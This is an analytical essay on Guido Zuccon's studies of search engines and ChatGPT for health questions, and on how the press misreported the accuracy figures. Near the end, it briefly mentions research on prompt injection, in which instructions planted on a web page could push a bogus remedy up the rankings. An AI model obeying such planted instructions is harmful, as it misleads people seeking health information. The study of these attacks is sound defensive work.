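# Guido Zuccon on generative AI and web search for health advice

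## Zuccon's warnings about "Dr Google", 2015 to 2021

Guido Zuccon is a computer scientist at the University of Queensland in Brisbane who works on information retrieval, the study of how search systems find and rank documents. Much of his work concerns members of the public who look up health questions online. According to his staff page, *Professor Guido Zuccon*, he studied in Padova and Glasgow, was a postdoctoral fellow at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, from 2011 to 2014, and then taught at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) until he moved to the University of Queensland in 2018. He has also worked for Google since 2025. His long-time co-author is Bevan Koopman, a CSIRO researcher. Zuccon warned the public about search engines in 2015 and about chatbots joined to search engines in 2024.

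A web search engine, such as Google or Bing, returns a ranked list of existing web pages and leaves the reader to judge them. A large language model (LLM), such as the one used by the chatbot ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes an answer to a prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds documents and an LLM uses them to write an answer. Someone using a search engine may find a bad page or misread a good one. An LLM may write something false that is not based on any web page, and in a RAG system it may also repeat an error from a page that the search engine found. Up to 2021, Zuccon's public warnings were about search engines, which people often call "Dr Google" when they use them in place of a doctor.

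### The 2015 study

People who do not know the name of their complaint describe it instead, typing, for example, "hives all over body" where a doctor would write "urticaria". Researchers call this circumlocution. In *Diagnose This If You Can*, Zuccon, Koopman and Palotti (2015) tested how well Google and Bing handled such queries.

They took 26 queries from *Circumlocution in Diagnostic Medical Queries* (Stanton, Ieong and Mishra, 2014), a study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. Stanton and her colleagues had shown paid online workers pictures or short videos of people with a medical problem, and asked the workers what they would search for if they had the problem themselves. The queries covered eight symptoms: hair loss (alopecia), sores around the mouth (angular cheilitis), swelling from fluid (edema), bulging eyes (exophthalmos), bruising (hematoma), jaundice,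 psoriasis and hives.

Zuccon and his co-authors sent every query to both search engines from Australia on the same day and kept the top 10 results from each search, 520 in all. Eight graduate students and researchers at QUT judged whether each page would let a searcher work out the correct medical term. Zuccon's team deliberately chose assessors who were not medical experts, because most people who search for their symptoms are not experts either. The assessors marked 153 results as highly relevant, 87 as somewhat relevant, 54 as on topic but unreliable, and 226 as not relevant.

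The main measure was precision at 10, the share of the first ten results that the assessors judged relevant, averaged over all the queries. Google scored 0.49 when both grades of relevant page counted, and 0.31 when only highly relevant pages did. Bing scored 0.43 and 0.28. Google returned 81 highly relevant pages out of 260, and Bing returned 72. The first result was no better than the rest. Both engines scored 0.38 on a measure of the first result alone, equivalent to a relevant first result for ten of the 26 queries.

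One of the online workers typed the query "yellow eyes" for a picture of jaundice. A page about jaundice, with its causes and perhaps a photograph, would count as highly relevant, while a long list of symptoms that included jaundice would be only somewhat relevant. Pages trying to sell something, such as glasses for jaundice, were classed as "on topic but unreliable" and counted as failures. One of the actual results was the Amazon page for *Yellow Eyes*, a novel by R. G. Montgomery. Another query, "baldness in multiple spots", brought up a page about bald spots on cats. Such results are probably harmless because they are easy to recognise as irrelevant. But many of the irrelevant pages contained the searcher's words and pointed to a different symptom, which a layperson would find much harder to notice.

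The search engines' share of the blame is less clear. "Eye illness" was another of the jaundice queries, and an engine that returned good pages on conjunctivitis for it would have scored zero. When Stanton and colleagues tried to match a sample of their workers' queries to the right symptoms, they got only 56% right, even though the person doing the matching had picked the pictures. Some of the low precision therefore comes from queries that nobody could have answered with confidence. At least one query, "neck hematoma", has the opposite problem because it already contains the medical term.

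Zuccon and colleagues called the work an initial study and listed several limits. They used few queries and looked at each one separately, while real people search, read and search again. They also did not fully account for how reliable or readable the pages were. The design had further limits. Only one assessor judged the pages for each symptom, and the results came through interfaces meant for programmers, one of which Google had already deprecated. Most importantly, nobody in the experiment was trying to find out what was wrong with them, so the study measured what the engines offered but not how often people end up with a wrong diagnosis.

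### What Zuccon told the press

QUT's media office publicised the findings on 5 May 2015 in a release titled *Search engine self-diagnosis and 'cyberchondria'* (Kidd, 2015), which quoted Zuccon at length. He said that only about three of the first ten results were "highly useful" to someone trying to self-diagnose, and that only half of the ten were somewhat relevant. These figures match the paper, though the half includes the three and fits Google better than Bing. He added that people therefore either keep searching or get wrong advice, which could harm their health. That worry is reasonable, but he inferred it from the quality of the results and had not observed it.

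He also warned of "cyberchondria", saying that someone who searched for the symptoms of a bad head cold could end up believing they had something far more serious, "like an issue with the brain". He attributed this partly to the searcher's bias and partly to how search engines work, since pages about brain cancer are more popular than pages about the flu.

None of the 26 queries was about a cold or a headache, but *Cyberchondria*, a 2009 study from Microsoft Research, gives some support for this. White and Horvitz used the word for an unfounded escalation of concern about common symptoms after reading search results and other web content. They compared how often web pages linked "headache" to a brain tumour and to two harmless causes, caffeine withdrawal and tension. The brain tumour's share was 3% in a random sample of the web and 26% in the top ten results from Microsoft's search engine.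 The chance of developing a brain tumour in a given year is about 1 in 10,000.

White and Horvitz then studied the search logs of 8,732 people who had looked up common symptoms. In 5.3% of 11,158 sessions, the person went on to search for a serious illness or used graver terms, and in 7.4% they went on to search for a benign explanation. White and Horvitz called both figures lower bounds because their software recognized only a limited list of terms. After checking 250 of the remaining sessions by hand, they estimated that escalation might occur in about a third of sessions and a move to a benign explanation in about a quarter. They acknowledged that the logs cannot show whether anybody was frightened; some of these people may just have been curious. So the escalation Zuccon described does seem to happen, and search results did overstate rare diseases. Neither study tested his explanation,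 that popular pages about brain cancer draw people in.

Zuccon told QUT that search engines were "great for providing a wealth of information about illnesses and diseases", and that a search for "jaundice" by name would bring up plenty of useful results, but that they were "not the best option for trying to find out what's wrong with you". He made the same distinction in an interview for Discover's *Don't Trust Doctor Google*, saying that search engines did a good job with "clearly formulated medical queries" but "are not meant as a replacement for a medical professional". The 2015 experiment had no comparison group of queries that named the illness. To support the claim that search engines handle such queries well, Zuccon and his co-authors relied on earlier evaluation campaigns, in which research teams had built search systems for questions about named conditions.

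The release also contained a mistake. It said "the researchers" showed participants pictures of conditions like alopecia and jaundice and asked what they would search for. Stanton and colleagues had done that a year earlier, in a different country. Discover got this right. The mistake wrongly suggests that the Australian study watched people search.

CSIRO's own post about the research quotes only Koopman, who said that searching is easy for conditions you already know and harder when you have to tease out your symptoms. According to the post, many results led to rarer and more deadly diagnoses, but the paper doesn't quantify how serious the wrong answers were. A reader objected in a 2017 comment on the post that three out of ten "seems to be a pretty good strike rate". The objection has some merit, because a searcher needs only one good page and precision at 10 doesn't account for that.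 But the searcher also has to tell a good page from the seven others, some of which describe a different condition in the searcher's own words.

The paper got a lot of press coverage for a six-page conference paper. The University of Queensland counts more than 190 newspaper articles and more than 10 television and radio interviews in 2015. Some of the coverage claimed much more than the study had shown. City AM wrote in the headline of *The rise of Cyberchondria* that search engines "are wrongly making us believe we have terrible diseases", but the study had not measured what anyone believed.

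The 2015 scores also predate a change in how Google handled symptom searches. In June 2016 it began to show a list of related conditions above the results when someone in the United States searched for symptoms on a phone. Pinchin (2016), in *I'm Feeling Yucky :( Searching for symptoms on Google*, explained the change in terms close to Zuccon's, saying that health content on the web tends to lead people from mild symptoms to "scary and unlikely conditions".

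### The 2021 user study

Zuccon responded to weak search results by trying to improve search. A 2018 Australian Research Council grant of A$346,446, *Searching when the stakes are high*, funded his work on helping people make better health decisions with search engines, and Google funded a related project over the same years. One paper from this period filled the largest gap in the 2015 study by including human participants.

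*Search Engines vs. Symptom Checkers* (2021), by Cross, Mourad and colleagues including Zuccon and Koopman, compared web search with a symptom checker, a program that asks questions about a person's symptoms and then recommends what to do. Such programs are meant to spare people from choosing search terms and sifting through pages. When researchers at Edith Cowan University tested 36 of them, the first diagnosis was correct only 36% of the time, according to RACGP's *'Dr Google' wrong more often than not*, an article for Australian family doctors.

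The team recruited 64 adults with no medical training and gave each eight invented cases. In one, an 18-year-old brother has had a severe headache and fever for three days, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light (meningitis, an emergency). In another, a friend has a painful, swollen eyelid (a stye, which he can treat at home). Participants read each case, wrote down what they thought it was, chose how urgently to seek care and rated their confidence. Then they used one of two systems and answered again. Each person used a search engine built on Bing's results for four cases and a clone of the symptom checker run by Healthdirect, an Australian public health service, for the other four.

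People changed their diagnosis about 60% of the time after using either system, but this did not help them much. Cross and colleagues described the number of correct diagnoses as "generally very low" with both. The search engine did better in seven of the eight cases and tied in the other, a statistically significant difference. The comparison was not quite fair, because the Healthdirect checker advises on urgency and does not name a diagnosis, so its users had to guess. The two systems did not differ significantly on urgency, which the checker is built to assess. When people got the urgency wrong, they were slightly more likely to underestimate it.

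Confidence in the diagnosis rose with both systems. I think this is the more worrying result of the two studies, and the authors also thought it mattered, writing that "it is far worse to be made more confident in your wrong diagnosis".

Of the 64 participants, 32 preferred the search engine, 22 preferred the symptom checker, and ten had no preference or would use neither. Participants also found the search engine easier to use, but this may only reflect familiarity, since 47 had never used a symptom checker.

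The cases were invented and most participants were under 35, so people who are ill and frightened, or older, might behave differently. The study also tested only one system of each kind. Still, it found that people who searched the web for a diagnosis usually got the wrong one. Zuccon did not have this evidence in 2015, and it supports part of what he told the press that year.

Cross and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting a system that would guide people through questions, as a symptom checker does, but leave them free to explore and test their own ideas. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nineteen months after the paper. By then Zuccon had found that web search was a weak baseline for self-diagnosis, so a chatbot would not have to be very good to match it at that task. In 2023 he and Koopman asked ChatGPT a different kind of question: whether a particular treatment works.

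## The ChatGPT experiments of 2023

Zuccon and Koopman posted the first version of their study online in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. The final version, Koopman and Zuccon's *Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear* (2023), appeared in December at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. For the final version, they ran each experiment ten times, tried reversing the questions, and added a prompt that let ChatGPT answer "Unsure". Zuccon's later public statements about chatbots are based on this study, although the ChatGPT they tested was an early version that could process little more than one web page at a time.

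Earlier researchers had tried ChatGPT on medical exams. Koopman and Zuccon were interested in the public, so they used questions that someone might ask before trying a remedy, such as "Does apple cider vinegar work to treat ear infections?" In some experiments they gave ChatGPT only the question, and in others they added the text of a web page, which imitates retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which they call "retrieve-then-generate".

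### The questions and the web pages

The questions came from the Health Misinformation Track of TREC, a programme in which the US standards agency NIST gives research groups the same search problems and compares their systems. NIST lists Zuccon as one of the track's five coordinators in 2020. The ChatGPT study used questions from 2021 and 2022. Zuccon did not coordinate the 2021 edition, although the study's reference list wrongly names him as an author of that year's overview.

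Each question asks whether a treatment helps with a health problem. The organisers based the ground truth, a Yes or No answer, on a source they considered credible. For "Should I apply ice to a burn?" the answer is No, based on a page from UW Health, a hospital network in Wisconsin. The guidelines of the TREC Health Misinformation Track warn readers never to base medical decisions on these answers. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, reports that the 50 questions from 2021 are split evenly between treatments that work and treatments that don't.

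The 2021 edition also included about a billion English web pages, collected in April 2019. NIST's assessors read pages that the competing search systems had ranked highly and marked whether each page was useful, how credible it was, and whether it favoured the treatment, advised against it or was neutral. They ran out of time after 35 of the 50 questions.

A page's stance, meaning whether it is for or against the treatment, is separate from whether the page is correct. A page is correct if it favours a treatment that works, such as dexamethasone for croup (the example in the track's guidelines), or opposes one that doesn't, such as putting ice on a burn. The assessors judged stance without consulting the ground truth, so identifying the correct pages requires both their labels and the answer to each question.

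Clarke and his co-authors scored each search system on how closely its results matched an ideal list of helpful pages and how closely they matched a list of harmful ones. A standard ranking method not designed to favor correct pages scored 0.122 for helpful pages and 0.144 for harmful ones, so a chatbot that relied on such a ranking would often retrieve bad advice.

### How the experiments worked

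For the question-only prompt, Koopman and Zuccon asked ChatGPT 100 questions and told it to answer Yes or No and then explain. Software recorded the answer when a reply began with "Yes" or "No", and the two authors read the few replies that did not. They compared each answer with the ground truth.

They then repeated this with "Unsure" as a third option. Because the ground truth is always Yes or No, they scored every "Unsure" as wrong. In another variation, they reversed the questions, changing "Can X treat Y?" to "X can't treat Y?", and reversed the ground truth to match.

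The evidence prompt used only the 35 questions from 2021 for which NIST had judged the pages. For each question, Koopman and Zuccon took up to three pages that favoured the treatment and up to three that advised against it, using whichever came first in NIST's file. All 35 questions had three pages in favour, for a total of 105. For pages against, 23 questions had three, two had two, six had one and four had none, for a total of 79. Koopman and Zuccon gave ChatGPT one page at a time, presented it as the result of a web search, and told ChatGPT to consider the page along with its own knowledge and answer Yes or No.

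The paper prints two of these prompts, both for the question "Can folic acid help improve cognition and treat dementia?" The page in favour opens with a 2016 study in JAMA Psychiatry, which it presents as further evidence that high levels of vitamin B12 can slow the shrinking of the brain after 60. The printed extract does not mention folic acid. According to the page against, there is no evidence that folic acid, with or without B12, improves cognition in elderly people in general, but long-term supplements may help healthy older people who have high levels of homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood. Koopman and Zuccon do not give the ground truth for this question, so readers cannot tell which page counts as correct.

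Koopman and Zuccon acknowledged that they tested only single questions, while real users can ask follow-up questions, request a firm answer or supply more evidence. They also did not try other prompt formats, such as giving ChatGPT only the key passages of a page. Because they wanted to test what the public was using, they did not fine-tune the model (train it further) for health questions, and they left its randomness at the default setting and averaged the ten runs. ChatGPT's explanations often cited research and medical practice, but Koopman and Zuccon had not asked for sources and lacked the medical expertise to check these claims.

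### The results

The table gives the share of answers that matched the ground truth.

| Prompt | Questions | Yes or No only | With Unsure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100 | 80% | 33% |
| Question only, reversed | 100 | 56% | 4% |
| Question and one web page | 35 | 63% | 28% |

An accuracy of 80% is respectable for a general-purpose chatbot in 2023, and Koopman and Zuccon called it "quite effective". ChatGPT answered Yes 55% of the time, and its Yes and No answers were about equally likely to be wrong. Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, pointed out that the 2021 question set was public early enough to have been in ChatGPT's training data.

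The scores in the last column are low mostly because "Unsure" was counted as wrong. With the evidence prompt, ChatGPT answered "Unsure" 62% of the time and Yes or No only 38% of the time. Since 28% of all its answers were correct, about 74% of its Yes or No answers were correct, compared with 63% when it had to choose one or the other. The 28% figure, which CSIRO publicised in 2024, therefore does not mean that ChatGPT gave the wrong advice 72% of the time.

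Koopman and Zuccon used the question "Will drinking vinegar dissolve a stuck fish bone?" to explain why they scored "Unsure" answers this way. The correct answer is No. ChatGPT answered "Unsure" and added that vinegar might help to break the bone down but was "not a guaranteed solution". That is hardly neutral, since someone with a bone in their throat could easily read it as a reason to try vinegar. Other "Unsure" answers covered the whole range of opinion on a treatment, and Koopman and Zuccon worried that readers would pick out whatever matched their existing views.

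The "Unsure" option also affected answers to some questions more than others. When the treatment worked, ChatGPT usually answered "Yes", sometimes "Unsure" and never "No". When the treatment didn't work, it answered "Unsure" in the vast majority of cases. It was therefore least likely to give a definite answer about false health claims, where a plain "No" would be most useful.

The vinegar example does not justify treating all "Unsure" answers as errors, though it is persuasive about that one answer. Koopman and Zuccon noted that the explanations often mentioned limited or conflicting evidence and often suggested seeing a health practitioner. For some treatments that is good advice. Nobody outside the research team read the answers, so the study could not show what people would do after reading them. Koopman and Zuccon said this needed user studies. They also warned that drinking vinegar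 can be fatal, but the case report they cited, by Shields, Rolf and Hunsaker in 2016, concerns a death from forced ingestion.

Reversing the questions by adding a negative cut ChatGPT's accuracy from 80% to 56%, an effect Koopman and Zuccon called "quite insidious", but the scoring may explain some or all of the drop. In English, "No" is an ambiguous reply to "Vinegar can't dissolve a fish bone?" It can mean "No, it can't" or "No, that's wrong", and the scoring allowed only the second meaning. If ChatGPT replied "No, vinegar can't do that", the software would have recorded a mistake even though the advice was right. ChatGPT hardly ever said Yes to a reversed question, and a program that always said No would score 50% on a set with equal numbers of each answer, which is close to 56%. Koopman and Zuccon do not discuss this ambiguity, and the first word of each reply is not enough to tell how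 much of the drop is real.

### Did correct pages make the answers worse?

The result Koopman and Zuccon stressed most was that ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% with the question alone to 63% with a web page. They wrote that this was at odds with the idea of using RAG to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make up. RAG is supposed to make answers more reliable, so a 17-point loss would be a serious problem for it.

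However, the 80% comes from 100 questions and the 63% from 35 of them, all from 2021. The paper does not give the question-only score for those 35, which is the figure to compare with 63%. Those 2021 questions may well be harder than the rest. When Fernández-Pichel and his co-authors gave GPT-4, a stronger model, the same type of prompt for both years, it got 88% of the 2022 questions right and 68% of the 2021 questions. Each of the 35 questions is also worth almost three percentage points, even though each was run ten times.

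The prompts differed in other ways too. The evidence prompt demanded a Yes or No, but ChatGPT often replied in some other form. The authors had to classify these replies by hand as Yes, No or Unsure, and they counted Unsure as wrong. ChatGPT also answered Yes more often with a page than without one (62% against 55%), but 57% of the pages favoured the treatment.

The cases where the page changed ChatGPT's answer are better evidence, because both answers are to the same question, which avoids the problem of the two question sets. Koopman and Zuccon found that when an answer flipped from Yes to No or from No to Yes, the new answer was wrong 68% of the time. A flip to a wrong answer must have started from a right one, so about two thirds of the flips made the answer wrong and one third corrected it. The flips did more harm than good, but somewhat less harm than random flips would have done. If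 80% of ChatGPT's answers were right to begin with, 80% of random flips would have made the answer wrong.

None of this shows what kind of page lowered accuracy. Koopman and Zuccon wrote in their results that evidence lowers accuracy "even when that evidence is supporting", but in their conclusions they wrote "even if the evidence is correct". These claims differ because a "supporting" page favours the treatment, whether or not it is correct.

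At least 30 of the 105 supporting pages in the experiment recommended a treatment that the ground truth rejects. Of the track's 50 questions from 2021, 25 were about treatments that don't work. NIST left out 15 questions, so at least ten of those 25 were among the remaining 35, each of which had three supporting pages. If the 35 questions split as evenly as the full set, the number of wrong pages is about 52.

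Suppose ChatGPT correctly answers No when asked whether to put ice on a burn, but switches to Yes when given a page that recommends ice. The paper would count this as a correct answer spoiled by supporting evidence, but it only shows that bad information can mislead the model. Showing that correct evidence does harm would require cases like dexamethasone for croup, where ChatGPT correctly answers Yes but switches to No when given a page that agrees. Koopman and Zuccon break down the results by ChatGPT's original answer and by the page's stance, but do not report accuracy separately for pages that agree with the ground truth and pages that contradict it. Readers could calculate these figures by combining the raw results, which Koopman and Zuccon made public, with the track's answers.

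They reported that supporting pages turned correct answers into wrong ones slightly more often than contrary pages did. But they used a third more supporting pages than contrary ones and seem, from the diagram, to have compared counts. If so, a supporting page may have been less likely than a contrary page to have this effect. They also observed that evidence rarely corrected a wrong answer. This is less surprising given that a supporting page agrees with ChatGPT when it wrongly answers Yes.

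The February preprint made the more modest claim that information in a prompt can override what the model learned in training, and that this made the answers worse in these experiments. Pages with incorrect information would be enough to explain that result. Koopman and Zuccon keep this reading in the introduction to the final paper, where they write that the correctness of the information in the prompt can strongly affect the answer. The stronger reading appears in the conclusions and is the one that reached the public, through the title of a 2024 CSIRO press release, *Good evidence confuses ChatGPT when used for health information*.

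Correct pages may still have sometimes led the 2023 version of ChatGPT to wrong answers. Koopman and Zuccon saw pages with the same stance affect the answer very differently, and said that they had not analysed why. Some pages were long or strayed off the subject, as the folic acid page seems to, and this might make even a correct page misleading. But the published figures fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that wrong pages caused most of the loss in accuracy. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) later tested correct and wrong pages separately on the same 2021 collection, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They found that GPT-4.1, a much newer model, was right 88.9% of the time with no page, 98.2% with a correct page and 37.7% with a wrong one.

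## The April 2024 statements and how they were reported

CSIRO (2024) publicised the study in a press release on 4 April, four months after the conference and fourteen months after the first preprint. The release contains statements by Zuccon, Koopman and their two institutions, along with unattributed claims from CSIRO's press office.

### Who said what

CSIRO quoted Zuccon only once. It first paraphrased him as noting that major search engines are integrating LLMs with search through RAG. In the quotation, he says the study demonstrates that the link between LLMs and search is "still poorly understood and controllable", and that this results in inaccurate health information. He presumably meant poorly controllable as well as poorly understood.

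In 2015, Zuccon had warned people that search engines were a poor tool for self-diagnosis. In 2024 he criticised a kind of system, but did not advise the public to avoid chatbots or return to ordinary search.

The experiments mostly support what he said. Koopman and Zuccon could not explain why two pages with the same stance sometimes had very different effects, so "poorly understood" is fair. ChatGPT was also hard to control. It often failed to follow the instruction to reply only Yes or No, and it tended to agree with the page even when it would have given the opposite answer without it.

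"Demonstrate" is a little strong, though, because the study didn't use a search engine. The researchers chose the pages and supplied them one at a time, whereas a real search engine would choose the pages itself and might supply several. In the paper, Koopman and Zuccon say more cautiously that their set-up "provides insights into" a typical RAG system. The pages also did not cause all the wrong answers. Koopman and Zuccon reported in the preprint that when ChatGPT answered wrongly with a page, about half the time it had also answered wrongly from the question alone.

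The other quotations are Koopman's. He said that continued research was needed "to inform the public about risks" and to help people get more accurate answers, and that LLMs could greatly improve how people access information. He also gave the release's only explanation for the results: "We're not sure why this happens," but since it happened whether or not the evidence was correct, "perhaps the evidence adds too much noise, thus lowering accuracy". Zuccon did not repeat this guess. If noise were the main problem, correct pages should also lower accuracy, but Amirshahi and colleagues later found that correct pages helped a newer model.

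The release ends with a disclaimer on behalf of CSIRO and the University of Queensland, saying that current LLM technology is promising but lacks the evidence to justify using it in real health care. This is the broadest caution in the release, and it is not attributed to either researcher. It also goes beyond the study, which did not test ChatGPT in a clinic or with patients.

CSIRO's press office called the study "world-first". The study was new in putting web pages into the prompts, but other researchers had already tested ChatGPT on health questions. Koopman and Zuccon's paper cites one of them, Benoit, who found that ChatGPT diagnosed 75.6% of written cases correctly and judged the urgency correctly in 57.8%.

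### How 80% became 28%

CSIRO's release presented the results as a single decline. ChatGPT scored 80% when given only the question and 63% when also given evidence, and accuracy "was reduced again to 28 per cent" when ChatGPT could answer "Unsure". The release omitted a fourth result, which was that ChatGPT scored 33% with the "Unsure" option and no evidence.

Adding the Unsure option to a bare question lowered accuracy from 80% to 33%, or 47 percentage points. Then adding a web page lowered it by only 5 more. In CSIRO's order, the page comes first and lowers accuracy by 17 points, and the Unsure option lowers it by another 35. The option therefore accounts for between about two thirds and nine tenths of the total fall, depending on which change comes first. Even the 5-point drop is uncertain because of the mismatch between the 100 questions and the 35, and CSIRO mentioned only the 100.

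CSIRO also did not tell readers that the study counted every "Unsure" as wrong, so they could take the 28% accuracy figure to mean that ChatGPT gave bad advice 72% of the time. With a page and the Unsure option, only about ten answers in a hundred were plainly wrong, compared with as many as 37 when ChatGPT had to choose Yes or No. The option cut plainly wrong answers by almost three quarters, but it also meant 35 fewer right answers per hundred. "Accuracy was reduced again" is a poor description of this trade-off, whose value depends on what people do with an "Unsure" answer.

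Koopman and Zuccon scored "Unsure" this way because the test collection has only Yes and No answers, and because they thought some hedged answers, like the one about vinegar and the fish bone, were dangerous. This is a reasonable choice for a research paper that explains it and prints all four scores. Reporting the right, wrong and unsure answers separately would have been clearer for the public.

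### "Good evidence" and "more evidence"

The release's headline, *Good evidence confuses ChatGPT when used for health information*, goes further than the published results, which include no separate score for correct pages. The claim comes from the paper's conclusions, though, and Koopman repeated it in the release.

In the preprint, the two researchers had described the same drop to 63% differently, writing that "incorrect evidence is able to deceive the model" into giving a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise have answered correctly. This description is close to the opposite of CSIRO's headline, and the results support it better. A more accurate headline would have been that web pages, some of them wrong, can lead ChatGPT to abandon a correct answer.

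The opening sentence of the release is less well supported. According to CSIRO, "the more evidence given to ChatGPT the less reliable it becomes", with accuracy falling as low as 28%. But Koopman and Zuccon gave ChatGPT either one page of evidence or none, and never compared larger and smaller amounts. There was little room for more, since the median page was 1,845 tokens long (here, roughly words and punctuation marks) and only about 2,200 tokens would fit beside the question. Accuracy fell from 63% to 28% when they added an answer option but no evidence, yet someone who read only the release could easily take 28% as the score for the most evidence.

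### Overconfidence

Neither Zuccon nor Koopman said in the release that ChatGPT was overconfident, a common criticism of chatbots that give wrong answers with unwarranted certainty. They had not measured overconfidence, since they never asked ChatGPT how sure it was, and its Yes and No answers were firm partly because they told it to choose one or the other.

Their closest finding is about too little certainty, not overconfidence. When ChatGPT could answer "Unsure", it did so for most of the treatments that don't work. Such an answer can still do harm by leaving a false claim uncorrected, for example about using vinegar for a stuck fish bone. Some of this doubt was justified, because the remaining Yes and No answers were right more often (74% against 63%).

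In the 2021 user study, people became more confident in their diagnosis after searching, even though they were usually wrong. The ChatGPT study had no participants, so it could not show whether a chatbot has the same effect.

### The coverage

Most of the coverage reprinted or lightly rewrote the release. Medical Xpress' *Good evidence confuses ChatGPT when used for health information, study finds* (2024) is a near copy without the disclaimer. Healthcare in Europe's *Study* kept the disclaimer and used Zuccon's sentence as a pull quote. GovTech Review, an Australian trade site, ran CSIRO's text a week later. None of them included the missing 33% figure.

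The rewrites introduced new errors, the most important of which was a change of one word. The researchers called their prompts "evidence-biased" because each page leaned for or against a treatment. Mi3's *ChatGPT's health advice accuracy plummets the more evidence supplied, landmark study reveals* (2024) used the phrase "evidence-based prompt" instead. In medicine, "evidence-based" is praise for advice that rests on sound research, so the new wording suggests that ChatGPT did worse when given good science. Mi3 described the news service that produced the item as an "evolving AI project" with human editors, and posted the story on the morning of the release. Journalists elsewhere made the same error, in InnovationAus' *Not what the doctor ordered* and under the headline of The Week's *ChatGPT's accuracy affected by evidence-inclusive health queries, study shows*.

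Medical Forum, a magazine for doctors, changed the finding in another way when Martin wrote in *Don't ditch the doctor yet…* that ChatGPT becomes less reliable with "more prompts" and that "giving it more details" lowered its accuracy. This could be bad advice for patients, because the extra text in the experiments was a web page written by someone else, and nobody tested what happens when people add their age, symptoms or medicines. The full headline of Cosmos' *Asking ChatGPT a health-related question?* also advises readers to "keep it simple".

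InnovationAus was one of the few outlets to go back to the paper. It quoted the researchers' warning about relying on RAG to reduce hallucinations, which is the part closest to Zuccon's own concern. The researchers had said the 63% result was "at odds" with that approach, but InnovationAus applied the remark to the 28% score. The Week's account was less misleading because it left out the 28% score.

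Not every outlet reported Zuccon's single sentence in full. Cosmos cut "and controllable" without marking the omission, which removed half of his complaint. The Indian Sun's *ChatGPT's health advice missteps* (2024) changed the sentence to a remark that understanding how LLMs interact with search is "crucial". The Week left out both Zuccon and his point that search engines were building the same combination into their products.

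The numbers were also still being reported after the model that produced them had gone out of use. *AI Health Advice Has Gaps* (Beech, 2025), a New Zealand local news item published on 29 December 2025, repeated the 80%, 63% and 28%, although the chatbot tested was by then almost three years old. The item did not mention that the tests dated from 2023, and it went on to suggest a paid online doctor's service and a free health phone line.

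### Koopman's interviews

The outlets that added interviews spoke to Koopman. He appeared on the Brisbane radio station 4BC. In its web introduction to the conversation, *Doctor warns people to exercise caution when turning to ChatGPT*, the station said in its own words that most people who ask ChatGPT medical questions receive "wildly inaccurate advice". That does not fit the study, in which ChatGPT got 80% of plain questions right.

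Koopman was more positive in a longer interview for Particle, a Western Australian science site. Evans, in *Using AI-driven chatbots to deliver the future of healthcare*, quotes him calling the 80% "probably quite good", since some questions were tricky and others resembled old wives' tales. Koopman also described the next phase of the research, comparing ChatGPT with Google. Preliminary results showed that people would rather ask a chatbot and get an answer than "browse a set of search results", though he expected ChatGPT to be less effective.

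This preference does not extend to every interactive tool. In the 2021 study, more people preferred the search engine to a symptom checker that asked them questions. Koopman concluded that developers should keep the chat style that people like and put a reliable language model, "or at least AI system", behind it. He thought it was too late to tell people not to use the technology: "That horse has bolted already." He said people look up health information even when they are advised against it, so the task is to reduce the risk and build new platforms that give good information.

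Pulse+IT, an Australian health technology publication, asked its readers the same question, whether it was too late to stop consumers using generative AI for health information. Their suggestions ranged from banning AI in health information software to public education and more funding to improve the technology.

Evans also spoke to two people outside the study. Sean Stevens, who chairs the digital health group of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, said that people can "go down a rabbit hole" and become convinced that a cough is cancer. Zuccon had much the same worry about search engines in 2015. Stevens was also concerned that a chatbot could reassure someone before serious disease had been ruled out. Chris Bain, a professor of digital health at Monash University and a former hospital doctor, had told ChatGPT under a false name that he had chlamydia. It replied that it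 was sorry he had a sexually transmitted infection, although chlamydia can also cause eye and respiratory disease. One exchange cannot show how often ChatGPT makes such assumptions. Bain was just as worried that the system now held a name and address linked to the infection, a risk that the accuracy tests did not address.

Koopman told Evans that it was more important to measure what people decide to do after using these systems than whether the answers were correct. He said that a good decision, such as going to a GP, was "really what we care about". By that standard, an "Unsure" that sent someone to a doctor could count as a success, although it counts as a failure in the 28% score. ChatGPT's explanations often suggested seeing a health practitioner.

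## Replacing web search or combining it with AI, 2025 and 2026

Zuccon does not seem to have commented to the press on AI answers in search, health chatbots or the future of search engines since April 2024. In 2025 he became a research scientist at Google Research Australia while keeping his post at the University of Queensland. Google had funded some of his earlier research, including the project *Searching for Better Health*, which ran from 2018 to 2022. He made the 2024 statement after that project ended and before he joined the company.

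Zuccon's new job is relevant because Google now runs a system of the kind he criticised, and any future comments he makes on its AI search products will be about his employer's work. Google's AI Overviews use an LLM to summarise web pages above the search results. They reached Australia in October 2024, six months after Zuccon's statement, according to Information Age's *How Google's AI Overviews cost Thomas his job*. A year later Google added AI Mode, which Purtill (2025) described as a chatbot-like form of search in *How Google's AI Overviews are affecting Australian news websites*.

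### Zuccon's research since 2024

Most of Zuccon's recent papers are about combining search and LLMs. *RARR Unraveled* (2025), which he wrote with Koopman and three others, examines the components of RARR, a method that looks up evidence for an answer after an LLM has written it, then corrects it. RAG searches before the LLM writes. *Evalugator* (2026), also with Koopman, is a tool for testing RAG systems without labels (human judgements of which pages or answers are good). Labels take a long time to produce, which is why the ChatGPT study could test web pages on only 35 questions.

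Another 2026 paper by Zuccon, Koopman and two colleagues examines how vulnerable LLMs are to prompt injection (instructions planted in a text for an LLM to follow) when they rank search results. Someone selling a bogus remedy could in principle plant such instructions on a web page to move it up the results. *Preaching to the ChoIR* (2025) discusses lessons that information retrieval should share with AI, and presents the shared views of its twelve authors.

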